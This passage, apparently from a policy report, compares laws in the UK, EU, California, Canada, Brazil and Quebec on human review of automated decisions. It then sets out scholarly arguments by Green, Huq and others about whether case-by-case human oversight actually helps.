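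The reviewer should see all the data the system used, consider any new evidence, and be able to change the outcome. The deadline is the same as in the EU, normally a month. The ICO also wants organisations to track the results, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. An agency that finds such a fault could reopen every decision it affected, including those nobody disputed. This would do much to protect people who stay silent, but Article 22C does not require it.

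### The Joint Committee's criticism

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined how well British law protects people from harm by AI, taking more than 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, includes accounts of systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities.

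*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) summarises the Committee's conclusion that people know too little about how organisations use AI in decisions and lack effective ways to challenge those decisions. This threatens the right to an effective remedy, on which review on request depends. The Committee wants clearer and stronger rules on automated decisions, and thinks "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" doesn't amount to meaningful involvement or intervention. In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, says the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output, and needs permission, practical power and enough time to act on it.

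These criticisms apply just as much to a human who decides beforehand, so they don't count against review on request in particular. In its summary, the Committee calls for better safeguards but does not ask Parliament to bring back the old prohibition.

The Committee recommends a duty to disclose the use of AI in any system with significant effects on people, with a "full and comprehensible explanation" of its purpose (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). This would help people who might want a review, because Article 22C requires information only about decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The wider duty would also cover software that advises an official, so people could find out about it even if the agency believed its official had made the decision.

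The government's reply was due by 14 November but had not appeared when the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) went online on 1 December. In the letter, human rights and technology groups urge the Prime Minister to introduce an AI bill.

### California's opt-out and human appeal

California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to larger companies and those that handle a lot of personal data, but not to government agencies. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about loans, housing, education, jobs, pay or healthcare. Human involvement exempts a decision from the rules only if the person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority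 to change the result.

The business must notify people before it uses the technology on them. The notice must explain what the technology is for, how it works and what rights people have, including the right to ask afterwards how the business used it in their case. People can also opt out, in which case the business must decide some other way. British law has no equivalent, since Article 22C gives people rights only over decisions that software has already made.

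However, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It must explain how to appeal, and the reviewer has to consider what the person submits. Suppose a landlord screens 500 applicants with software, and 100 of them opt out. Staff must assess all 100, including many the software would have accepted. If the landlord offers an appeal instead, only the rejected applicants have a reason to use it. Most businesses will probably choose the appeal for this reason, so California may end up with something close to the British system, plus advance notice.

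Job applicants could have fewer rights, because an employer can skip both the opt-out and the appeal if it uses the software solely to assess how well candidates would do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The employer must still give notice, but a rejected applicant who thinks the software misread her CV has no right under these rules to have a person review it. Workers facing dismissal will have stronger protection from July 2027, when a separate law, SB 947, bars employers from firing or disciplining people solely on the output of such a system (SmarterArticles, *No Robo Bosses Act*, 2026).

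### Brazil's review without a human

Brazil's data protection law of 2018 originally gave people a right to have a "natural person" review decisions that software alone made and that affected their interests, such as decisions about their credit profile. President Michel Temer removed the reference to a natural person that December, before the law took effect. In 2019 Congress tried to restore human review with a softer clause that let the data protection authority adjust the requirement to the size of the business and the amount of data. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and reduce the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand.

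A Brazilian who is refused credit automatically can demand a review, but the bank may have software carry it out. She can also ask for the criteria behind the decision. If the bank refuses to disclose them, citing trade secrecy, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

A software review can help in some cases. If the bank had the wrong income on file, a program with the right figure would give a different answer, and a language model could read a letter explaining the borrower's circumstances. But running the same program on the same data will normally produce the same refusal. A borrower with an unusual but legitimate case also can't count on finding anyone at the bank who has the authority to make an exception, or anyone who has to answer for not making one. Human reviewers mainly add this authority and accountability, and a reviewer without the authority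 is not much better than Brazil's software.

Since September 2023, Quebec's privacy law has required businesses to tell people that a decision was fully automated no later than when they announce its result. People can then present their case to an employee who is in a position to review the decision.

### People who don't ask

All these laws rely on the person the decision went against to ask for a review. Some people don't know that software made the decision. Others know but are seriously ill, struggle with the language, or are busy looking for somewhere to sleep. An employee may not want to annoy the employer. The main objection to review on request is that the people with the most to lose by staying silent are often the least able to complain. In the housing example, the result depended on how many of the 100 wrongly refused people came forward.

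Supporters usually reply that organisations must tell people about their rights. British law imposes a strong duty to do this, but compliance looks poor, at least in hiring. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Many didn't tell candidates about the automation or make sure they could challenge it.

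Better enforcement would help, but the design is also flawed. An organisation must send the notice only if its decision had no meaningful human involvement, and the organisation is the first to judge whether it did. An employer who sincerely believes a manager's click counts as meaningful involvement will send nothing. The rejected candidate then never learns there was anything to challenge, so nobody tests the employer's belief. The Joint Committee's broader disclosure duty would largely solve this.

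Simple procedures help people who know about the decision but can't face a dispute. A refusal letter could give a phone number where the person can say "I think this is wrong" without citing a law or filling in a form. An adviser or relative could call instead. The ICO recognises that people who challenge a decision may in practice be using all their rights at once, so an organisation has no good reason to make them apply separately for a hearing, a review and an appeal. Even the simplest procedure won't help someone who has stopped opening their post.

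Suspending the decision during the review reduces the harm from delay. Under US Medicaid rules, for example, someone who requests a hearing before a cut takes effect generally keeps their coverage until the hearing decision. With such a rule, the month that British organisations have for a review would matter much less. But some people will hesitate to use it if they may have to repay the money after losing. It also doesn't help first-time applicants, who have no existing benefit to keep, so they need either a provisional payment or a very fast review.

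None of this helps people who can't know about the decision, like the child whose hotline call the software closed. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has a useful rule for the police. If telling a suspect about an automated decision would damage an investigation, the police may withhold the notice and the other safeguards. But they must then reconsider the decision without being asked, as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement. A legislature could extend this duty to child protection and to any other automated decision that the affected person has no way of discovering.

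## How AI laws and sector rules decide when a human is needed

Data protection rules in Europe, Britain and California apply to decisions, so someone refused a loan can ask whether a person took part in the refusal. Most AI laws classify systems instead. If a law lists programs that rank job applicants, the maker of such a program and the employer using it have duties however many people it ranks. The law can require that people be able to supervise the program without requiring anyone to read a particular application. Laws about one kind of decision, such as dismissal or the refusal of medical care, tend to require more human involvement.

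### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest of these laws. Under Article 2, it covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU even if they are based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended Act). Its main duties fall on *providers*, who develop a system, and *deployers*, the organisations that use it.

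A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs a safety assessment, such as a medical device or a lift. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Under essential services, for example, Annex III lists software that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, software that assesses creditworthiness, and software that prices life and health insurance.

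Like any list of named decisions, Annex III has gaps. It doesn't include car insurance, or a landlord's program for choosing tenants unless the program assesses their creditworthiness. The European Commission can add uses to the list. Article 22 of the GDPR could apply to an automatic refusal of a flat, because whether the article applies depends on the decision's effect on the person.

The Act also excludes military systems, so it does not cover the weapons for which the case for a human decision is strongest. Its introduction excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Australian computer that cancelled 964 payments worked this way, so it would probably not have counted as AI.

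Under Article 6(3), a provider can argue that a system on the list isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting claims by language
- improve work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result
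- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption, so a program that ranks applicants by their likely performance stays high-risk even if a manager makes every hiring decision. The provider first judges whether a system qualifies, and must document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request.

The last item on the list is riskier than it looks. A program might summarise a hardship claim for an official and leave out the sentence about an eviction. The official would then decide without the most important fact, and the high-risk rules may never have applied to the program.

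### What the Act requires of the people in charge

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence is good reason to reject it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

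Neither article requires a person to decide, or even look at, each case. Suppose a benefits office uses a system that decides 5,000 claims a day. Two trained officials watch the error rates, read 100 of the files, and can reverse any decision or halt the system. The office could probably satisfy both articles, although nobody has read the other 4,900 files. It would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in force.

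The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, sets a higher standard in a paper on human oversight. It counts oversight as meaningful only if people's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. It considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. The two officials might contribute very little by that standard. But the definition doesn't bind deployers under the AI Act, and testing whether the officials meet it would require comparing the system's decisions with and without them.

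Article 14's looser duty has the advantage of fitting oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context. For example, an implanted defibrillator that used AI would not need a cardiologist to approve each shock.

### Two people for a face match

The Act comes closest to requiring case-by-case review in Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification. Such systems identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing a face in street footage with a database. Checking that a traveller matches their own passport doesn't count. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it.

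The word "separately" is important. If two reviewers would each wrongly accept 20 of every 100 false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, only four would get past both. If the second reviewer simply follows the first, all 20 would. The Act's introduction suggests that an automatic log of the two verifications may be enough. This keeps the burden low but makes it hard for an inspector to tell whether both reviewers judged the match themselves or just clicked to confirm it.

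Even here, the reviewers have to confirm only who the person is. Whether the police should then arrest him is a separate decision. When police use live facial recognition in public or search recorded footage for a suspect, other provisions forbid decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a match. Those provisions resemble the EU's rule for air passengers.

The two-person rule also has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which applies when EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Governments have most reason to identify strangers in these fields, so national laws could exempt many of the systems that justify the rule. The wording is unclear about whether one person must still verify the match when the exception applies.

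### An explanation without a review

Article 86 is the only one of these provisions triggered by a decision about an individual. It applies when a deployer bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. A person who thinks the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

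The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't depend on the decision being solely automated. If a bank employee properly considers a credit score before refusing credit, the refusal might fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the applicant could still ask for an explanation. The AI Act also requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a similar disclosure duty.

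But Article 86 does not require anyone to reconsider the decision after explaining it. If the explanation shows that the bank used the wrong income, the applicant must rely on data protection law, an ordinary complaint or a court to get the refusal changed. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

### The new dates

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

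The new deadline for stand-alone systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Machinery is no longer subject to the full high-risk regime. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

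The delay covers the chapter on high-risk systems, which includes Articles 6, 14 and 26. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, is in a different chapter and appears to have applied since August 2026. A bank may therefore already have to explain the role of a high-risk system that it does not yet have to oversee. This would be odd, and a deployer might well argue that the right has no practical effect until the classification rules apply.

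A system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before these duties apply to it.

### Canada's four levels

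Canada's federal government has the clearest graded rule for when a human is needed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has been in effect since 2019 and binds about 97 federal institutions, though not the tax agency. A department must assess each system before using it and assign it to one of four levels. The level determines whether software may make the final decision.

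| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects of the decision | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software may make it |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software may make it |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A human must make it |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A human must make it |

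The boundary between Levels II and III appears in both the directive's 2023 version and the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which contains the proposals for its latest revision. Under the proposals, people would also check the quality of Level I and II systems and be able to override them, and departments would have to record every override. The government updated the directive in mid-2025. In the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, official guidance from May 2026, human involvement still increases with the level.

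A decision comes under the directive if it could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. That is about as wide as the trigger Global Partners Digital wanted from UNESCO. But the directive requires a human to make the decision only when the effects are more serious, judged partly by whether they can be reversed, much as UNESCO's adopted text does. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes software that only scores a client or summarises a file for an officer, which would cover the program that left out the eviction. A department therefore can't avoid the assessment by having an official sign each decision.

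The scoring is less reassuring than the table, because reversibility alone can't trigger the human requirement. Departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The questions on impact, which include reversibility, are worth up to 52 points, slightly less than the 55 for questions about data. The type of decision is worth up to eight. A system with the maximum for impact and type of decision, and nothing elsewhere, would score 60 points, or about 36%, which puts it in Level II, where software may make the final decision. Real systems will pick up points elsewhere too.

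Safeguards can also lower the level. A system with 88 points scores 52% and belongs in Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The system drops to about 44%, and the human decision is no longer compulsory. Rewarding careful departments makes sense, but even with an audit trail, a claimant whose circumstances didn't fit the form may have no one to explain them to. The guidance also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, so people can get less protection because a department doesn't know a system's effects.

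The Australian cancellations would have been a difficult case. The guide excludes programs that apply clear legal rules without replacing anyone's judgement, which would have excluded the software while cancellation was mandatory. Once the law made cancellation discretionary, the program was replacing a judgement. But Canada's directive applies to systems from before April 2020 only if someone significantly modifies them. Australia's system dated from 2018, and the problem arose because nobody had modified it, so the directive would not have applied.

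### Dismissal in California

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers AI systems used to discipline and dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026), Newsom had vetoed a predecessor that required employers to warn workers before using such systems, a duty he considered too burdensome. The new law requires notice only after the decision. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, called it the first law of its kind in the United States.

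The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss somebody. An employer that relies *primarily* on the system's output must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision.

The law requires human review before any dismissal that rests mainly on software, whether or not the employee complains. The reviewer may corroborate the software's output with personnel files, witness interviews or examples of the employee's work. The weakness is that the reviewer may also use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse scanner fails to record half of an employee's parcels, and software recommends dismissing her for low productivity. Her supervisor opens the scanner log, sees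 the same low numbers and confirms the recommendation. That might satisfy the law, although talking to her could have revealed the fault.

The law does not define "solely" or "primarily". An employer that gives a score the same weight as two other factors could say it did not rely primarily on the score, in which case it needs no corroboration and owes the employee no notice. The law partly guards against this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows in a legal proceeding that the employer used such a system to discipline an employee, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

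When an employer relied primarily on software, it must say so in a separate written notice when it tells the employee the decision. The notice must state that a human reviewed the decision and give a person to contact. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used, but has no right to a second review.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions let workers sue for damages, gave them a copy of their last 12 months of data, and covered the deactivation of gig workers' accounts. The final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. It refers to employees, so it may not help drivers like those who complained about Uber, and it doesn't cover job applicants. Unions can agree to waive it if their contract provides its own protection from algorithmic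 management.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a manager paid $40 an hour spends half an hour checking a dismissal, the check costs $20. The penalty alone makes that worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is above 4%. Courts can also order other remedies, including punitive damages, which may worry employers more. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that neglects its oversight duties could eventually be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

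### Refusals of medical care

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further for health insurance. Insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, and use software to assess whether the treatment is medically necessary. Under the law, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary.

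The reviewer must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances. This duty requires more than corroboration under SB 947, because an insurer's physician can't meet it just by checking that the software read its own data correctly. The software must also take the individual's clinical information into account, can't base its determination solely on data about groups, and must be open to inspection by regulators.

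In the earlier example of 10,000 refused scans, a clinician would have to consider every refusal. Insurers can probably still approve treatment automatically, because although one sentence in the law reserves every determination of medical necessity for clinicians, it refers back to an older provision about refusals and changes.

"Delay" is harder to interpret. If software approves most requests within seconds and sends the rest to a clinician, it makes those remaining patients wait longer. The law can hardly forbid that, since it requires a clinician's involvement. It may instead forbid software from holding a request without passing it on, which would matter to a patient whose condition is getting worse.

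SB 1120 covers only disputes about medical necessity. Software could still refuse a claim because the policy excludes the treatment or the patient's cover has lapsed, and a mistake about either could be just as dangerous. Many large employers also pay their staff's medical bills themselves, and federal law largely prevents states from regulating those plans as insurance. The law also doesn't specify how long a clinician must spend on each file, so an insurer could comply on paper while giving one doctor far too many files.

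### Broader rules that ask for less

California already defines high-risk automated systems as those involved in decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The wording is almost the same as in Article 22 of the GDPR, but in California it requires an inventory of the systems that state agencies use and doesn't give a person refused a benefit the right to have a human involved.

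The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, lets governments choose when to require a human. Where an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights, states must make effective procedural safeguards available, in line with existing law. The convention's explanatory report mentions human review before or after a decision as a possible safeguard. A state could therefore argue that it complies whether it requires an official to decide every asylum claim or lets software decide and offers an appeal.

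M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, treats US federal agencies' AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people timely human review and a chance to appeal. A system can be high-impact even if an official makes the final decision, so agencies have no incentive to add a token reviewer. But "suitable" and "where appropriate" leave agencies a lot of discretion, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations.

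Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, healthcare and several other services. It would have let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that applies from January 2027. The new law still lets people ask for human review after an adverse decision, but only to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. A lender could more easily claim that having an employee read an application for a $300 loan costs too much than that it is technically impossible.

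## The case against relying on case-by-case human review

Most laws on automated decisions treat having a person somewhere in the process as a protection. Human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American plans for government AI, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). Some legal scholars think relying on human review is a mistake, no matter which decisions require it. They argue that a person checking one case at a time will miss too many of the machine's errors, so governments should scrutinise the AI system itself and be more willing not to use it.

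### What Ben Green found in 41 policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a particular prediction or decision. His criticism is therefore of case-by-case review, not of monitoring a whole system, which the EU's AI Act also calls "human oversight".

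Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green considers this the weakest kind of restriction because officials already sign most of the government decisions that cause public protest, and an agency can avoid the restriction on the rest by adding a token reviewer.

Another 14 stress the official's freedom to overrule the software. Green argues that people tend to use this freedom badly, accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones.

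The last seven call for "meaningful" involvement, but Green doubts that the usual requirements for it help. Judges can already disagree with a risk score. Explaining the system sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more. Even trained staff find it hard to weigh all the relevant information, since a judge who has just seen a risk score may give risk more weight without noticing.

Agencies often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. But staff can find some mistakes without predicting anything, as when an employee phones a claimant and learns that the software used somebody else's payslip. Green's argument is much stronger when the reviewer has only the software's data and must predict the same outcome, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

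### How a weak check protects a bad system

Green also objects that an ineffective human check does harm by making a bad system look acceptable. He thinks an agency that expects its staff to overrule the software often should improve the software or stop using it.

Green finds the same problem in the Loomis judgment. The Wisconsin court praised risk scores for improving sentencing, but upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it can't change any decision, and that a score that can change decisions raises the same concerns that led the court to limit its use. This is slightly unfair to the court, which did let scores influence some things, such as the conditions of supervision. But it is a good objection to the idea that a judge can benefit from a score without being influenced by it.

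A nominal human check also shifts blame to the reviewer. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who called their work "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A detective who treats such a match as proof has made a serious mistake, but only after other people mistakenly bought the system and gave it to detectives.

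This weakens the argument that a human decision makes it clear who is responsible. An official who has 72 seconds for each file is easy to identify after a disaster, but somebody else chose the software and the workload. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it only a "second opinion" when people criticised it. An agency that shifts its description in this way can take credit when the software works and blame its staff when it fails.

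*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes a similar criticism, using the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It recommends testing what reviewers can actually do. Green goes further and would ban police facial recognition even if reviewers caught every false match, because he objects to the surveillance as well as the errors.

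### Institutional oversight

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it in high-stakes decisions. An agency would first ask whether the use crosses a "red line", in which case no amount of accuracy or review could make it acceptable. If it doesn't, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm has earned trust through open, rigorous testing. Green combines the two like this:

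| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people and software would work together, the agency must show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests running experiments first with ordinary people, because these are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. If the experiments don't show that reviewers can do the job, the agency cannot rely on them. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring the system, for instance by checking whether officials override the software more often for one racial group.

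The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could invite public comments, as they do for new regulations.

The requirement for evidence is the best part of this proposal, because an agency that says its reviewers are effective has to show it. Producing that evidence is also expensive. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), tests under the EU's AI Act will probably range from simple checklists to experiments, and experiments take a lot of expertise, so a small council might never manage one. Public approval is less reassuring, since a majority can approve a system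 that mostly harms people who rarely vote.

Approval before launch would also have missed the problem in Australia, because it arose only when Parliament later amended the law. Someone would have had to reopen the approval after the amendment to catch it.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) reach a similar position from research on how people work with machines. They want lawmakers to regulate the person and the software as one system, and to stop carelessly adding a human to make up for what an algorithm can't do.

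### Aziz Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, accepts that many government algorithms are badly flawed but denies that people have a general right to a human decision instead. He argues that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose an algorithm's design, data and purpose. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to have a person review the case after the software has classified someone. Huq considers the reasons that might justify such a right and rejects each.

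The first argument concerns accuracy. Under the law, people can demand a system with an acceptable error rate, but not a guarantee that every decision will be correct. Even the criminal standard of proof, "beyond a reasonable doubt", tolerates some wrongful convictions. Where people and software can do the same task, Huq thinks that the software will often make fewer mistakes and that adding a human reviewer tends to increase them.

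Some people want to take part in the decision, or feel that being judged by a machine insults their dignity. Huq answers that a rushed hearing before an official who dislikes you can be more humiliating than filling in a form. Some may also hope that a human will show them mercy, but nobody has a right to it.

A harder case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. An official looked into her case and found the error. Huq replies that appeals also attract people whom the software refused correctly, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors. A reviewer can't easily tell the two groups apart, and money or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. If Catherine's appeal reveals that the software lacks some relevant fact, the agency should add that fact for everyone.

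He cites federal sentencing as a warning. After the US Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

Huq is also unpersuaded by the demand for reasons. Governments often act without giving any, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and an algorithm's designers have already built their reasons into it. He rejects the complaint that software judges people as members of a group, because human predictions rely on generalisations too. He makes a partial exception for blame. Penalising someone because most people like them broke a rule does little to deter anyone, since obeying the rule wouldn't have protected that person.

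Finally, some critics fear that algorithms give governments and large companies too much power. Huq shares the worry but doubts that scattered individuals can correct the imbalance by asking for reviews.

He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by software that doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards. In *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a shorter version of the argument in Psyche, he would enforce this right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, because individual complaints give a distorted picture of where the errors are.

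The proposal needs a stricter standard than the word "calibrated" suggests. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, 5% of the people it rates at 5% turn out to have committed fraud. A program that gave every claimant the average risk of 5% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help the agency identify fraud. The industry's usual standards could also be low. Huq acknowledges that the common measures of false alarms can't all be equal across racial groups at once, so someone has to choose which measure of fairness to use.

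Huq also limits his argument to frequent decisions with plenty of past data and a measurable outcome, and excludes those with an ethical component. That leaves out the Australian cancellations. The computer applied its outdated rule correctly, so an audit measuring its error rate against that rule would have found no errors.

### When the model is better than its reviewer

*A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), an essay in The Regulatory Review, noted that AI had changed dramatically since Huq wrote. The argument has become bolder as a result. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) says people should have a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans, and organisations should have a duty to use it. In some circumstances, she would forbid people to intervene. Her example is aviation, where aircraft must be on autopilot to fly just 1,000 feet above one another.

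Performance in office work has moved in the same direction. Fortune (2025) reported a test of legal research in which lawyers scored 69% and four AI tools scored between 74% and 78%. The gap is small, and critics faulted the test for omitting some well-known tools, but models have improved since.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, analysts and managers do tasks from their own professions, either with one of 13 models or without AI. AI help improved the work on average. Newer models produced better work by themselves, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed flat. If reviewers behave the same way, a government could buy a much better model and see little improvement in its decisions. However, the participants were writing reports and analysing data, not reviewing decisions. They also earned the same bonus for a grade of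 five out of seven as for a seven, so they had little reason to aim higher than five.

Review becomes harder to justify as models improve. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer reverses 40 of the wrong refusals, but also 3% of the 900 correct ones, which is 27, so review removes 13 errors. Now suppose a better model wrongly refuses only 20 of 1,000 claims. The same reviewer reverses eight of the wrong refusals and about 29 of the correct ones, so review adds about 21 errors.

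However, these errors aren't equally bad. Eight people get money they need and are entitled to, while 29 get money they aren't entitled to. A legislature that considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful payment should keep the reviewer. Accuracy alone can't settle how to weigh the two errors. People who make this version of the argument often count every error equally, which is itself a judgment about how bad each one is.

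*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that when police use general-purpose models for analysis, a reviewer can find an error only by already knowing the right answer or working it out independently. An officer can work it out by rereading all the evidence, but then the model has saved very little time.

### What the critics of review leave out

The strongest replies concern how the affected person is treated, rather than accuracy. Even if a model is right 99 times in 100, the person it wrongly refuses still gets no explanation and no chance to respond. Huq is right that governments often act without giving reasons, but stopping someone's only income is very different from declining to hear an appeal. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that debates about oversight usually focus on the professional who uses the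 system and neglect the person it affects. Green's experiments have the same gap if they measure only whether officials decide well.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) agree that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, but argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and perhaps never will be. Together, these claims support having a person decide without an algorithm's recommendation instead of checking one. Green's table has the same answer for decisions that need a lot of discretion.

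Audits are also slow to help individuals. If an agency wrongly refuses 100 people a month, an annual audit might not discover the fault until it has harmed 1,200 people. Correcting the software protects later applicants, but those 1,200 get nothing unless the agency reopens their cases. An agency that knows about the error in Catherine Taylor's case should probably correct it, even if Huq's answer to her, that an error alone doesn't establish a wrong, is sound as a theory of rights.

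*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on autonomous diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, gives a stricter version of this reply. It would require a way for a patient or clinician to get human review before the diagnosis takes effect, however well the system performs.

An agency can both audit randomly chosen refusals, which would include people who never complain, and hear appeals, which could expose a new fault within days. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the type of supervision to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions involving large sums or vulnerable people and broader monitoring elsewhere. It warns that reviewing only overall performance "sees individual harm late". The agency would still have to measure whether its reviewers help, as *READY or Not* (2026) proposes for AI agents in business, because adding audits doesn't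 make a bad reviewer better.

### Higher stakes don't make a reviewer better

The critics' argument applies to both thresholds. A life-and-death rule would leave reviewers more time for each case, but extra time doesn't help a reviewer who has no independent information. Green also reports that even training can't eliminate automation bias.

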